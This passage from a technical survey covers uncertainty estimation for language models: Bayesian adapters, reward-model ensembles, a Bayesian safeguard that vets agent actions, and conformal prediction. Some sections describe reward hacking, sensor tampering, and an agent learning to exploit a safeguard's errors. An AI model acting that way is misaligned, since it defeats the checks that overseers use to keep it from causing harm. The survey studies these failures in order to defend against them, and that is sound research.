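In a second test, which needed no larger model, the researchers chose a likely next token and began the prompt with the text followed by that token. They then repeated the text without the token. They expected a model that lacked a fact to copy the token, and a model that knew many continuations were possible to be less influenced by it. This resembles asking for the joint probability of two labels for the same drawing. A language model can process one answer and then predict another, so its user isn't limited to a single distribution per question.

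The hint test worked moderately well for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, with an AUROC of about 0.7, but did little better than chance for Pythia models. The probe is more convincing, but it uses the larger model as a stand-in for the truth. If neither model knows a fact, the label will probably be aleatoric, so the probe learns to classify shared ignorance as inherent randomness. The probe also requires access to a model's internal activity, which companies with closed models don't give their users.

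The results show that a single network can provide some of the information people used to get from disagreement among models, but they don't offer a reliability guarantee.

### Intervals that contain the truth

Kompa and colleagues also measured the coverage of 95% intervals on nine datasets with numerical outcomes. These are the lowest and highest figures for each method:

| Method | Lowest coverage | Highest coverage |
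|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 90% | 96% |
| Variational inference | 91% | 98% |
| Deep ensemble | 39% | 92% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 36% | 92% |

The figures make ensembles look worse than they should. Kompa and colleagues trained 40 networks and used the middle 95% of their predictions as the interval, which reflects disagreement between the networks but omits the noise in the outcome. If all 40 had learned the best possible prediction, the interval would have had no width and would almost never have contained the outcome. In the original procedure for deep ensembles, each network also predicts a variance, which would have widened the intervals. The results still show that the range of the networks' predictions is not a prediction interval for the outcome, though users may read it as one.

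Language models also give intervals that are too narrow. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked models to estimate quantities to the nearest power of ten, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The 99% intervals from several small commercial models, now dated, contained the right answer about 65% of the time.

Asking GPT-4o mini for a higher confidence level barely improved the coverage of its intervals, which was 63% for a target of 90%, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model draws on only part of the probability distribution each time, and that its interval is built as if that part were the whole. If the part contains a share β of the probability, an interval with a target of c has a coverage of β × c. With β = 0.65, the formula gives 59%, 62% and 64%, which roughly fits the results.

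Token probabilities gave better coverage than written intervals. Epstein and colleagues had GPT-4o mini answer with a whole number, the power of ten, and read the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens. They then added answers to a set, starting with the most likely, until its total probability reached the target. Coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% for the three targets, so the token probabilities contained information about unlikely answers that the written intervals left out. But the sets with a 99% target still missed the correct answer 10% of the time, which is unsafe for many purposes. Conformal prediction can correct the coverage without a Bayesian posterior.

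### Learning from new evidence

Exact Bayesian inference also guarantees that doubt shrinks on average as data arrive. If a coin's probability of heads is initially equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, the posterior variance after n tosses averages 1 / (6(n + 2)). The corresponding standard deviation is 0.29 before the first toss, 0.12 after ten and 0.04 after a hundred. A surprising toss can still increase doubt, as when a coin that has always landed heads lands tails.

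A released language model usually has fixed weights, so new evidence can reach it only through the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues' fine-tuned models tended to become more confident when the prompt contained relevant hints. In their paper on the knowable and unknowable, Ahdritz and colleagues also trained a small model on artificial questions with two possible answers. A marker in each question showed whether its answer was fixed or chosen at random each time the question appeared. When the prompt included an answer, the model adopted it if the question had a fixed answer, but its prediction stayed near 50/50 if the answer was random.

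This is how a Bayesian would respond, and the model learned it from ordinary next-token training. But it also adopted wrong answers, and real questions have no marker of whether the answer is fixed. No theorem guarantees that a chatbot changes its confidence by the right amount.

### Deciding with several hypotheses

The distinction between ignorance and chance matters most when someone can act on it. Papamarkou and colleagues list uses for Bayesian uncertainty, including handing a case to a human expert, postponing a decision until more data arrive, and choosing which experiment to run next.

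The X-ray example shows how much this information can be worth. Suppose a right decision about a cast is worth $1,000 and a wrong one nothing, so a decision based on a 50% prediction is worth $500 on average. If every X-ray has a clear answer that a specialist can recognize, consulting the specialist raises the average value to $1,000, so it is worth paying up to $500. If every X-ray is ambiguous, the consultation is worth nothing. The hospital can't tell from a calibrated 50% which situation it is in.

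A distribution over hypotheses also makes it possible to act cautiously. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a safeguard that checks each action an AI agent is considering. It uses a posterior over theories, which are complete hypotheses about how the world produces the agent's observations. Each theory gives a probability that the action will cause harm. Suppose there are four:

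| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 2% |
| C | 8% | 60% |
| D | 2% | 100% |

The probability of harm averaged over the posterior is 8%, so a safeguard with a 10% limit would allow the action. But if C is true, the risk is 60%.

The cautious rule keeps every theory whose posterior probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones. It then takes the highest probability of harm among those theories as its estimate. With α = 0.05, the rule keeps A, B and C but drops D, because D's posterior probability of 2% is less than 0.05 × 100%. The estimated probability of harm is therefore 60%, and the safeguard rejects the action.

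The rule comes with a bound. Let P* be the prior probability of the true theory. With a probability of at least 1 − α/P*, the true risk never exceeds the estimate, for any action at any time. The proof has three steps:

1. As data arrive, the expected value of 1 divided by the true theory's posterior probability never increases.
2. The probability that this posterior ever falls below a fraction δ of P* is therefore at most δ.
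3. Set δ = α/P*. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below α. The rule then always keeps the true theory, so the estimate is at least as high as the true risk.

If the four theories were equally likely at the start, P* is 25% and the bound holds with at least 80% probability. The bound doesn't require independent observations, so it still applies when the agent's own actions change what it observes.

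The cautious rule also helps prevent cheating by tampering with a sensor. Suppose that under one theory harm means someone gets hurt, while under another it means a sensor records someone getting hurt. The theories make the same predictions as long as the sensor works, so no amount of data will separate them. With a small enough α, the rule is very likely to keep both. If tampering with the sensor is harmful under the first theory, the safeguard can reject it too.

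The guarantee requires excessive caution. Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten options, and a reward above a threshold caused an explosion. There were 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about the rewards, so a 99% guarantee would require an α of about 0.00001. When α was close to zero, the safeguard rejected almost every action. With intermediate values, it performed about as well as averaging over the posterior, sometimes with fewer explosions and sometimes with more.

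The bound also fails if the true theory has a prior probability of zero, and it assumes an exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the posterior quickly, but correcting for the networks' errors is an open problem. They warn that the agent could learn to exploit those errors.

Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout never provided this bound. It requires a posterior over theories of the world that includes the true one. These methods compare a few weight settings of one architecture, and nobody has reason to believe that any of these settings is the true theory.

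## Ensembles and Bayesian methods on a small part of the model

Ensembles and Bayesian methods become practical for a large language model when developers apply them to a small part of it and keep the rest fixed. Researchers have mainly tried this with adapters, which fine-tune a model for a task, and with reward models, which score answers during RLHF.

### Putting a distribution over an adapter

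Each layer of a pretrained network multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₀. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

h = W₀x + BAx.

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank-8 adapter has a matrix A with 8 rows and a matrix B with 8 columns. Fine-tuning adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. After training, the developer can add BA to W₀, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

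*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) argues that Bayesian methods suit fine-tuning better than pretraining, where the datasets are huge and calibration is already good. Laurence Aitchison, who co-wrote the paper, later argued against Bayesian averaging in single-pass pretraining.

Even for an adapter, a bell curve that describes how every pair of parameters varies together takes too much memory. A rank-8 adapter for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B can have about 4.5 million parameters, which is only 0.06% of the model but still gives 20 trillion pairs. The methods below therefore use simpler descriptions of the uncertainty.

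**Adapter ensembles.** The developer trains M adapters from different random starts on the same fixed model and averages their predictions, as *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023) describes:

p(y | x) = (1/M) Σ p(y | x, W₀ + B_m A_m), for m = 1 to M.

**Laplace-LoRA** fits a Gaussian around the weights of one trained adapter, with covariance (F + λI)⁻¹. F measures how sharply the loss curves, and λ comes from the prior. The method then treats the model's output scores as a linear function of the adapter's weights, which turns uncertainty about the weights into uncertainty about the scores. For example, if one of two answers scores 3 points higher than the other, its probability is 95%. If that gap has a standard deviation of 2, averaging over its possible values lowers the probability to about 87%.

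**BLoB.** *BLoB* (2024) applies the variational method of Blundell and colleagues to adapters. Every entry of A gets a mean and a standard deviation, while B stays an ordinary matrix:

W = W₀ + B(A_μ + A_σ ∘ ε), where ε is random noise.

Training adjusts B, the means and the standard deviations together.

*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) adds noise to the matrix A of a trained adapter. It scales the noise in each row so that the layer's weights vary equally in all r directions the adapter can reach. A search then finds the largest noise level that keeps the log loss on a reference dataset within a tolerance, typically 0.3%, of its original value. The resulting spread therefore depends partly on a tolerance the developer chooses, much as the spread of Monte Carlo dropout depends on the dropout rate.

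**ScalaBL.** This method puts only r random numbers between the two matrices:

W = W₀ + B diag(s_μ + s_σ ∘ ε) A.

Each number strengthens or weakens one of the adapter's r components. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that switches each component on or off with a learned probability. This method needs only 520 extra parameters for all of Llama 3.1 8B.

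**BaLoRA.** Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026), in *BaLoRA*, let the amount of noise depend on the input. A small extra network computes a number α(x), and every entry of A becomes

A_ij × (1 + √α(x) × ε_ij).

If α(x) is 0.04, each entry typically varies by 20% of its value. A user who doesn't need an uncertainty estimate can set the noise to zero and merge the adapter as usual.

For a single 4,096 × 4,096 layer at rank 8, the methods compare as follows:

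| Method | What varies | When the uncertainty is estimated | Extra numbers to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten adapters | A and B | In ten training runs | 589,824 |
| Laplace-LoRA | A and B | After training | Curvature matrices |
| BLoB | A | During training | 32,768 |
| Training-free Bayesianization | A | After training | One noise level for the whole model |
| ScalaBL | 8 scaling factors | During training | 16 |
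| BaLoRA | A, by an amount that depends on the input | During training | A small network |

BaLoRA's main results for language models concern accuracy rather than uncertainty. Llama 3 8B answered 78.6% of a set of difficult science questions correctly with BaLoRA, compared with 71.2% with ordinary LoRA. Coscia and colleagues measured calibration on images, where the differences were tiny. On a benchmark with a hundred classes, for example, the calibration error fell from 4.25% to 4.12%. In predicting a property of porous materials, BaLoRA's uncertainty had a correlation of 0.35 with the size of the error, compared with 0.31 for an ensemble of LoRA adapters, and the researchers call both correlations moderate. BaLoRA's prior is unusual because its width depends on the learned weights, whereas a Bayesian prior should be fixed before the data arrive.

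### Do Bayesian adapters beat temperature scaling?

Earlier studies mostly compared Bayesian adapters with ordinary ones, which are often badly overconfident. For example, in *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 30 billion parameters and reduced calibration error by up to 84% relative to standard LoRA, using about 1.2 times the training resources. This comparison doesn't show whether a simpler correction would have worked as well.

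Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, made that comparison. They fine-tuned Qwen3 text models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and vision-language models with 2 to 8 billion, and included temperature scaling, which divides a model's scores by one fitted number. The sampling methods averaged ten predictions. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the expected calibration errors were:

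| Method | 0.6B model | 4B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.209 | 0.073 | 0.046 |
| LoRA with temperature scaling | 0.056 | 0.039 | 0.031 |
| Adapter ensemble | 0.175 | 0.062 | 0.023 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.122 | 0.087 | 0.152 |
| Training-free Bayesianization | 0.110 | 0.050 | 0.027 |
| BLoB | 0.052 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| ScalaBL | 0.046 | 0.028 | 0.018 |

Temperature scaling alone cut the smallest model's error by 73%. BLoB did only slightly better, and ScalaBL's advantage over temperature scaling was about one percentage point at each model size. Samplawski co-developed ScalaBL, but the paper recommends temperature scaling to people who mainly want a well-calibrated classifier.

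The differences are small partly because the models had little to learn from such benchmarks. On the harder of two similar sets of science questions, fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. According to Samplawski and colleagues, Bayesian adaptation in these cases amounts to a computationally demanding way to recalibrate a model that already answers most of the questions correctly.

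The results were more favourable to Bayesian methods on Winogrande, where a model has to decide which of two people or things a sentence refers to. The dataset comes in several sizes, and every run used 5,000 training steps with four examples each. The smallest training set was therefore repeated 125 times and the largest about twice. These are the calibration errors of the 8-billion-parameter model:

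| Training examples | Passes over the data | Ordinary LoRA | Temperature scaling | Adapter ensemble | BLoB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 125 | 0.264 | 0.132 | 0.252 | 0.126 |
| 640 | 31 | 0.227 | 0.126 | 0.198 | 0.108 |
| 2,558 | 8 | 0.170 | 0.103 | 0.119 | 0.066 |
| 10,234 | 2 | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.052 | 0.035 |

BLoB's advantage over ordinary LoRA shrank from 0.138 to 0.018 as the training set grew. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian adapters are most useful when training data are scarce. But the runs with the least data also repeated each example the most times, so part of the advantage may come from BLoB being less affected by repetition. Stopping ordinary LoRA training earlier might have achieved some of the same improvement.

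Temperature scaling did clearly worse than BLoB on the two larger training sets, even though it had 30,164 separate labelled questions to fit its one number. With the largest training set, it raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's log loss from 0.650 to 0.694. A temperature of 1 leaves the predictions unchanged, so a properly fitted temperature can't raise the loss on the questions used to fit it. Those questions probably differed from the test questions. Temperature scaling needs held-out data similar to the data the model will be used on, while BLoB needs none.

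In one case, the Bayesian method BLoB achieved a low calibration error by keeping the model from learning the task. With 160 Winogrande examples, the smallest model had a calibration error of 0.020 with BLoB and 0.407 with ordinary LoRA. But with BLoB it answered only 50.2% of the two-option questions correctly, and its log loss was 0.694 nats, almost exactly the 0.693 it would get by giving each option a 50% probability every time.

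### Unfamiliar inputs and the cost of sampling

Bayesian adapters can reduce overconfidence on unfamiliar questions. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on elementary science and then tested it on college chemistry and physics. Ordinary LoRA had calibration errors of 32% in chemistry and 38% in physics. BLoB, a Bayesian adapter, reduced them to 15% and 12%, and an ensemble of adapters reduced them to 19% and 27%. The comparison did not include temperature scaling.

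Samplawski and colleagues did include temperature scaling when they added noise to medical images and asked an 8-billion-parameter model questions about them. Ordinary adapters stayed confident in their wrong answers even when the noise was heavy. BLoB, ScalaBL, Laplace-LoRA and training-free Bayesianization produced much more uncertainty, but temperature scaling was competitive with them here too. A general reduction in confidence can therefore explain much of the apparent response to unfamiliar data.

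Most of these tests used multiple-choice questions, but Zhang and colleagues had the model write free-text answers to trivia questions. They sampled several settings of the adapter, generated an answer with each, and used the share of matching answers as the confidence. BLoB had a calibration error of 4.5% and an AUROC of 0.82. They reported results only for Bayesian adapters, so the comparison doesn't show how much better these are than sampling repeatedly from an ordinary adapter.

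A Bayesian adapter adds little training time but is much slower to use. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements, BLoB took 6% longer to train than ordinary LoRA. Evaluating it on a Winogrande test took 1,058 seconds instead of 104, because each of the ten samples requires a run of the entire network. The samples can run one after another, so they need no more memory than a single adapter. Laplace-LoRA avoids the repeated runs, but it was still slower than ordinary LoRA in Samplawski and colleagues' tests, and its memory use grew steeply with model size.

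Users can save time by replacing every random value with its average and running the network once. Zhang and colleagues report that their method remained competitive when they did this. But this produces only one prediction, so users can no longer measure disagreement between predictions.

### Using disagreement to choose training data

Temperature scaling can't supply that disagreement, so Samplawski and colleagues also tested active learning, where the choice of examples to label can depend on it. The model's task was to look at the graph of a function and pick the matching equation from four options. The procedure was:

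1. Start with ten labelled graphs and train a new adapter on them.
2. Draw 1,000 unlabelled graphs at random and give each a score.
3. Add the labels of the ten highest-scoring graphs to the training set.
4. Train a new adapter on the larger set and repeat.

The score was the entropy of the prediction for ordinary and temperature-scaled adapters, and the disagreement term of the entropy formula for the Bayesian methods and ensembles. Under the disagreement term, a graph scored zero when every sampled adapter gave the same uncertain prediction.

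All the Bayesian approaches except Laplace-LoRA had a lower log loss than the ordinary adapters. ScalaBL did especially well, followed by adapter ensembles and training-free Bayesianization. BLoB had been among the best-calibrated methods, but here it did only about as well as Monte Carlo dropout. So a method's calibration on a fixed dataset is a poor guide to how well it chooses new data.

The methods in the experiment differed in how they trained as well as in how they chose examples. A Bayesian adapter trained on a few dozen examples might have a lower loss even if another method had chosen them. Samplawski and colleagues suggest that ScalaBL did well because its restricted form prevents overfitting on small datasets. The result is good evidence for using Bayesian adapters in active learning, but weaker evidence that choosing examples by disagreement found better ones.

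### What a shared backbone hides

All adapters for a model share the same pretrained network, called the backbone. If the backbone learned a false date for a battle during pretraining and the fine-tuning data never mention the battle, ten adapters will probably all give that date. Disagreement among adapters mostly reflects the different ways they can fit the fine-tuning data.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much disagreement is lost when models share part of their training. They trained small language models that predict text one byte at a time and made copies at different points. Each copy then continued with the remaining data in a different order. The researchers compared the copies' ensemble spread with that of models trained separately from the start. If b is the amount of shared training and T is the total, the lost share of the spread was approximately

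0.857 × (b/T)^0.445.

The formula gives these losses:

| Shared part of training | Spread lost |
|---|---|
| 1% | 11% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 90% | 82% |

The exponent is close to ½, so the early part of training matters most. Sharing only the first tenth removes almost a third of the spread. The last row is an extrapolation, because the last copies to separate did so after 62.5% of training. It probably understates the loss, because the formula would leave 14% of the spread in models that share all their training, when such models are identical and have no spread.

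Pairs of adapters trained from the latest checkpoint had a quarter to half the spread of pairs of full copies trained from the same checkpoint. By the formula, the full copies retain about 30% of the spread of independent models, so the adapters retain roughly 8% to 15%. Even with the rank increased to half the layer's width, the adapters had less than half the spread of the full copies.

The researchers also tried rewarding models for disagreeing. This increased the spread at every size, but it made the individual models worse by nearly as much, so the ensemble's predictions hardly improved.

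These were small models, and their adapters continued pretraining instead of learning a new task. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mention another study in which adapter ensembles had good diversity and calibration on classification tasks, but that study compared them with other models fine-tuned from a shared backbone. Adapter ensembles may therefore capture uncertainty about a new task reasonably well but miss most of the uncertainty left over from pretraining.

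### Ensembles of reward models

A reward model is a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and scores new answers. In RLHF, the language model is trained to get high scores. It can do this by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, which is called reward hacking or overoptimization. For example, it may write longer answers if the reward model overrates length.

Several reward models are less likely to make the same mistake than one. Suppose three of them score a sound answer 7, 7 and 7, and a flawed answer 10, 10 and 2. There are three common ways to combine the scores:

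| Rule | Sound answer | Flawed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Lowest score | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 7.0 | 5.9 |

The mean favours the flawed answer, while the other two rules penalize disagreement and favour the sound one.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares these rules using a "gold" reward model as a substitute for people's true preferences. Ensembles almost always did better than a single reward model. In tests where the system generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score, the two cautious rules showed no overoptimization, but taking the mean led to overoptimization when 25% of the training labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving too far from the original language model.

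How well these ensembles work depends on how different their members are. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared ensembles of reward models that were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared a pretrained network and differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds outperformed single reward models, but the separately pretrained ensembles generalized better. This fits the later finding that shared training reduces disagreement.

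But even the ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did not eliminate reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found several kinds that persisted because all the reward models made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation. As an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel, and the language model approaches the one that the members' average reward would produce. If the members share a bias, that average is wrong. Suppose every reward model overrates bulleted lists by 2 points and also makes independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging 100 models reduces the random error to 0.1 but leaves the 2-point bias unchanged.

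A full ensemble also multiplies the computation needed to score answers. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tests a design that needs less computation, in which one network has three small output layers, or heads, each producing its own score. With a 1.3-billion-parameter network, this worked about as well as three complete reward models and needed one pass over the training data instead of three. However, the complete models apparently started from the same pretrained network, so the test doesn't show that heads can replace separately pretrained models.

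### Choosing comparisons with a hundred heads

Google DeepMind researchers have used many more heads for a different purpose, deciding what to ask people. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model. Their reward model is an epistemic neural network, which has an extra input Z that selects one of several hypotheses. It scores an answer Y to a prompt X as r(Y | X, Z).

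When Z = 0, the score is the best estimate, given by a single head. Each value of Z from 1 to 100 selects a pair of small networks whose outputs are summed. One network keeps its random starting weights, while the other is trained on the labels. Where there are plenty of labels, the trained network learns to compensate for the random one, so all the pairs reach similar scores. Where there are few, the random outputs remain and the pairs disagree. All the heads share one backbone, and together they add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

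Training proceeds in batches of 64 prompts:

1. The language model writes 16 answers to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs.
2. For each pair, every head from 1 to 100 computes the probability that a person would prefer the first answer. If its scores are r₁ and r₂, this is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).
3. The system selects the pair for which these probabilities have the largest variance and asks which answer is better.
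4. The label updates the backbone and the best-estimate head, and then the trainable part of each of the other heads. The backbone stays fixed during this second update.
5. The language model trains on the new reward estimates, and the next batch begins.

If every head gives a pair 50%, the variance is zero and the system queries another pair. If half the heads give it 90% and half give it 10%, the variance is 0.16 and the pair is a strong candidate for a query.

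In one example from the paper, the task is to classify a comment about water-rich foods as positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a person's choice between them would reveal almost nothing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched conventional RLHF with 200,000. The conventional version collected all its labels on answers from the original model before training began. Part of the improvement came from updating the models continuously. A version that did this but chose pairs at random also did much better than conventional RLHF, and choosing pairs by disagreement brought a further large gain. The continuous versions also needed a small positive constant added to every training signal, or their performance eventually collapsed.

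In the experiment, a reward model built from Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices supplied the labels instead of people. The same model judged the finished models, so exploiting its flaws would not have lowered their scores. Asghari and colleagues chose a reward model much larger than the 9-billion-parameter models being trained so that its preferences would be more complex and the results more likely to carry over to people.

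The paper also projects a 1,000-fold gain, with a million labels doing the work of a billion. This figure comes from fitting the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

to the results of each method, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one label each. The projection therefore extends the new method's curve 5-fold and the conventional method's curve 5,000-fold. The measured gain is about 10-fold.

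An ensemble can help choose which pairs to label even if its confidence estimates are unreliable. Its heads only have to disagree more about informative pairs than about uninformative ones. But if all the heads make the same error on a pair, they agree, and the system is unlikely to request a label for it. The language model trains on the best-estimate head alone, so the other hundred heads improve the choice of pairs to label but don't directly prevent reward hacking.

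## Guarantees and warnings that need no distribution over weights

Bayesian adapters and reward heads restore some of the disagreement that a single model lacks, but they don't guarantee any particular error rate. Conformal prediction guarantees one for any model, even a badly calibrated one, because it uses questions with known answers to measure how low the model tends to rate the right answer. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits Vladimir Vovk and collaborators with developing the theory over several decades.

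### Setting the threshold

Suppose a user wants sets of answers that contain the right one 90% of the time, and has 99 questions with known answers that the model didn't train on. The procedure has three steps:

1. Give each of these calibration questions a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer.
2. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q. With n calibration questions and an accepted error rate α, k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
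3. For a new question, return every answer whose score is at most q.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 15%. The set has two answers when a model gives four options 70%, 20%, 6% and 4%, but only one when it gives one option 97%.

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that swapping the new question with any calibration question would not change their joint distribution. Random draws from one source satisfy this. If there are no ties, exchangeability makes the score of the new question's right answer equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99 scores. The new score is at most q exactly when it is among the 90 smallest, so the set contains the right answer with probability 90/100.

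In general the coverage is k/(n + 1), which is never below 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). A 90% target requires at least 9 calibration questions, a 99% target at least 99, and a 99.9% target at least 999. With fewer, the only set guaranteed to meet the target is the one that contains every possible answer.

This guarantee doesn't require a prior, a posterior or the assumption that the model family contains the truth. But it holds on average over both possible calibration sets and new questions. With 99 calibration questions, the coverage of a particular threshold typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

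### Sets of texts and shortened answers

Nobody can score every possible text. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, therefore built the set by sampling:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if its probability is too low or if it is too similar to an answer already in the set.
3. Stop when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 samples.

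If every sample independently had a 40% chance of being acceptable, the chance that all five samples fail would be 0.6⁵, or about 8%. In practice these chances are unknown, so the researchers tested many combinations of the three thresholds on calibration questions. They kept a combination if it failed so rarely that a true failure rate above the target was implausible. With 100 questions and a 10% target, a combination can fail on at most four questions, because a true failure rate of 10% would produce four or fewer failures only 2.4% of the time. Testing many combinations requires a further correction.

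The guarantee has two levels. For example, with 95% probability over the choice of calibration questions, at least 90% of new sets contain an acceptable answer. If no combination passes, the method abstains. This is bound to happen if there are too many questions for which the model can't produce an acceptable answer within 20 attempts.

Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, and the average failure rate never exceeded the target. On trivia, stopping rules based on the model's probabilities gave sets that were, on average, less than half the size of those made by drawing a fixed number of answers. But "acceptable" meant passing an automatic test. An X-ray report passed if a separate program extracted the same 14 labels from it as from the radiologist's report. The user also has to work out which report in the set is acceptable.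 *An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds* (2025) adapts the same procedure to answers written in a formal language.

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, return one answer and make it less specific until it is likely to be right. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is true wherever in the state he was born, so a vague claim works like a large set of precise ones. Their method for GPT-4 was:

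1. GPT-4 answers a question and splits its answer into separate claims.
2. It writes five more answers to the same question. A claim's score is the number of these that contain it.
3. For each calibration question, the researchers check the claims and find the lowest cut-off that removes every false one.
4. They take the k-th smallest of these cut-offs, with the same k as before, and remove every claim below it from new answers.

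The same proof applies, because the cut-off that a new answer needs is equally likely to take any place among the others.

On short biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, and GPT-4's answers kept around half of their claims. On questions people had typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, which required removing a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, a similar gain required removing only a tenth. Each dataset had just 50 questions, half of them used for calibration, and the measured share had a standard deviation of about 9 points across random splits.

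In one of the mathematics problems, GPT-4 had to add i⁵, i⁻²⁵ and i⁴⁵. It mistook i⁻²⁵ for i instead of −i, so it got 3i instead of i. The method kept some correct steps and removed the false ones, which left the user without an answer. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) notes that Mohri and Hashimoto consider an output factual if each claim is true on its own. This isn't enough for a chain of reasoning, because a true step may make no sense without the step before it.

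*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) proves a guarantee for the responses that a system accepts. The system multiplies scores for successive parts of a response and accepts it if the product is at least 1 − α. For example, scores of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95 give 0.92, which meets a 90% target. If the product equals the true probability that the response is correct, at least 1 − α of the accepted responses are correct. Users may find this more helpful than a guarantee that averages over all questions, but unlike ordinary conformal prediction, it requires accurate probabilities.

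### Averages, shifts and weak scores

A 90% guarantee applies to the average over all questions, so coverage can be much lower for some groups. If 80% of questions are easy and their sets contain the right answer 99% of the time, average coverage is still 90% when the sets for the hard questions contain it only 54% of the time. A developer can calibrate separately for groups known in advance, as long as each has enough examples. But *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* cites proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input when the data may come from any continuous distribution.

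Distribution shift breaks the proof, because the new score is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Suppose the threshold is 0.85 and users start asking about an unfamiliar subject, where the right answer's score exceeds 0.85 for 30% of questions. Coverage then falls to 70%. The sets may not grow, since a confidently wrong model still produces small ones. Updating the model also invalidates the threshold. AI agents are a particularly hard case, because their actions change the situations they meet. The cautious rule that Bengio and colleagues proposed for agents doesn't require exchangeability, but it requires an exact posterior over theories.

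The guarantee holds even if the score is useless, but the sets are then useless too. If the scores for a four-option question were random, a 90% target would produce sets with 3.6 options on average. For Mohri and Hashimoto's method, the equivalent is an empty answer, which counts as correct because it contains no false claim. Suppose the score is the number of samples, out of five, that repeat a claim, and more than 10% of the calibration answers contain a false claim that all five samples repeat. The cut-off for a 90% target would then be above the highest possible score, so the method would delete every claim from every answer.

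Conformal prediction still depends on a good measure of uncertainty. Ou and colleagues compared 21 uncertainty methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming, using five language models that included DeepSeek-V3. Two measures of agreement among a model's sampled answers performed best overall, but the results varied with the task and whether the model reasoned before answering.

### A second answer to the same question

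Conformal prediction doesn't show whether a prediction set is large because the model lacks knowledge or because the outcome varies. Two independent answers to each training question, such as two doctors' opinions on each X-ray, make it possible to distinguish these causes.

Suppose a model has to predict tosses of identical-looking coins from two bags. In bag A, every coin is fair. In bag B, half of the coins have two heads and half have two tails. The best prediction for a single toss is 50% heads for either bag. If the model sees a coin land heads and then predicts the next toss of that coin, the right probability of heads is still 50% for bag A, where the first toss reveals nothing new about the coin, but 100% for bag B, where it shows that the coin has two heads.

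Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, trained models to predict one answer and then a second one after seeing the first. They compare this to a student who copies from a neighbour, which helps only a student who doesn't know the material. After training, the model needs no outside help. The user presents its own guess y as if an expert had given it, and measures how much more likely the model then considers y:

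V(y) = p(y) × [p(y | an expert said y) − p(y)].

For heads, V is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 with bag A and 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 with bag B. If half of the coins landed heads 80% of the time and the other half 20%, one head would raise the probability of another to 68%, and V would be 0.09. This is the variance of the coins' true probabilities, since each is 0.3 from the average and 0.3² = 0.09.

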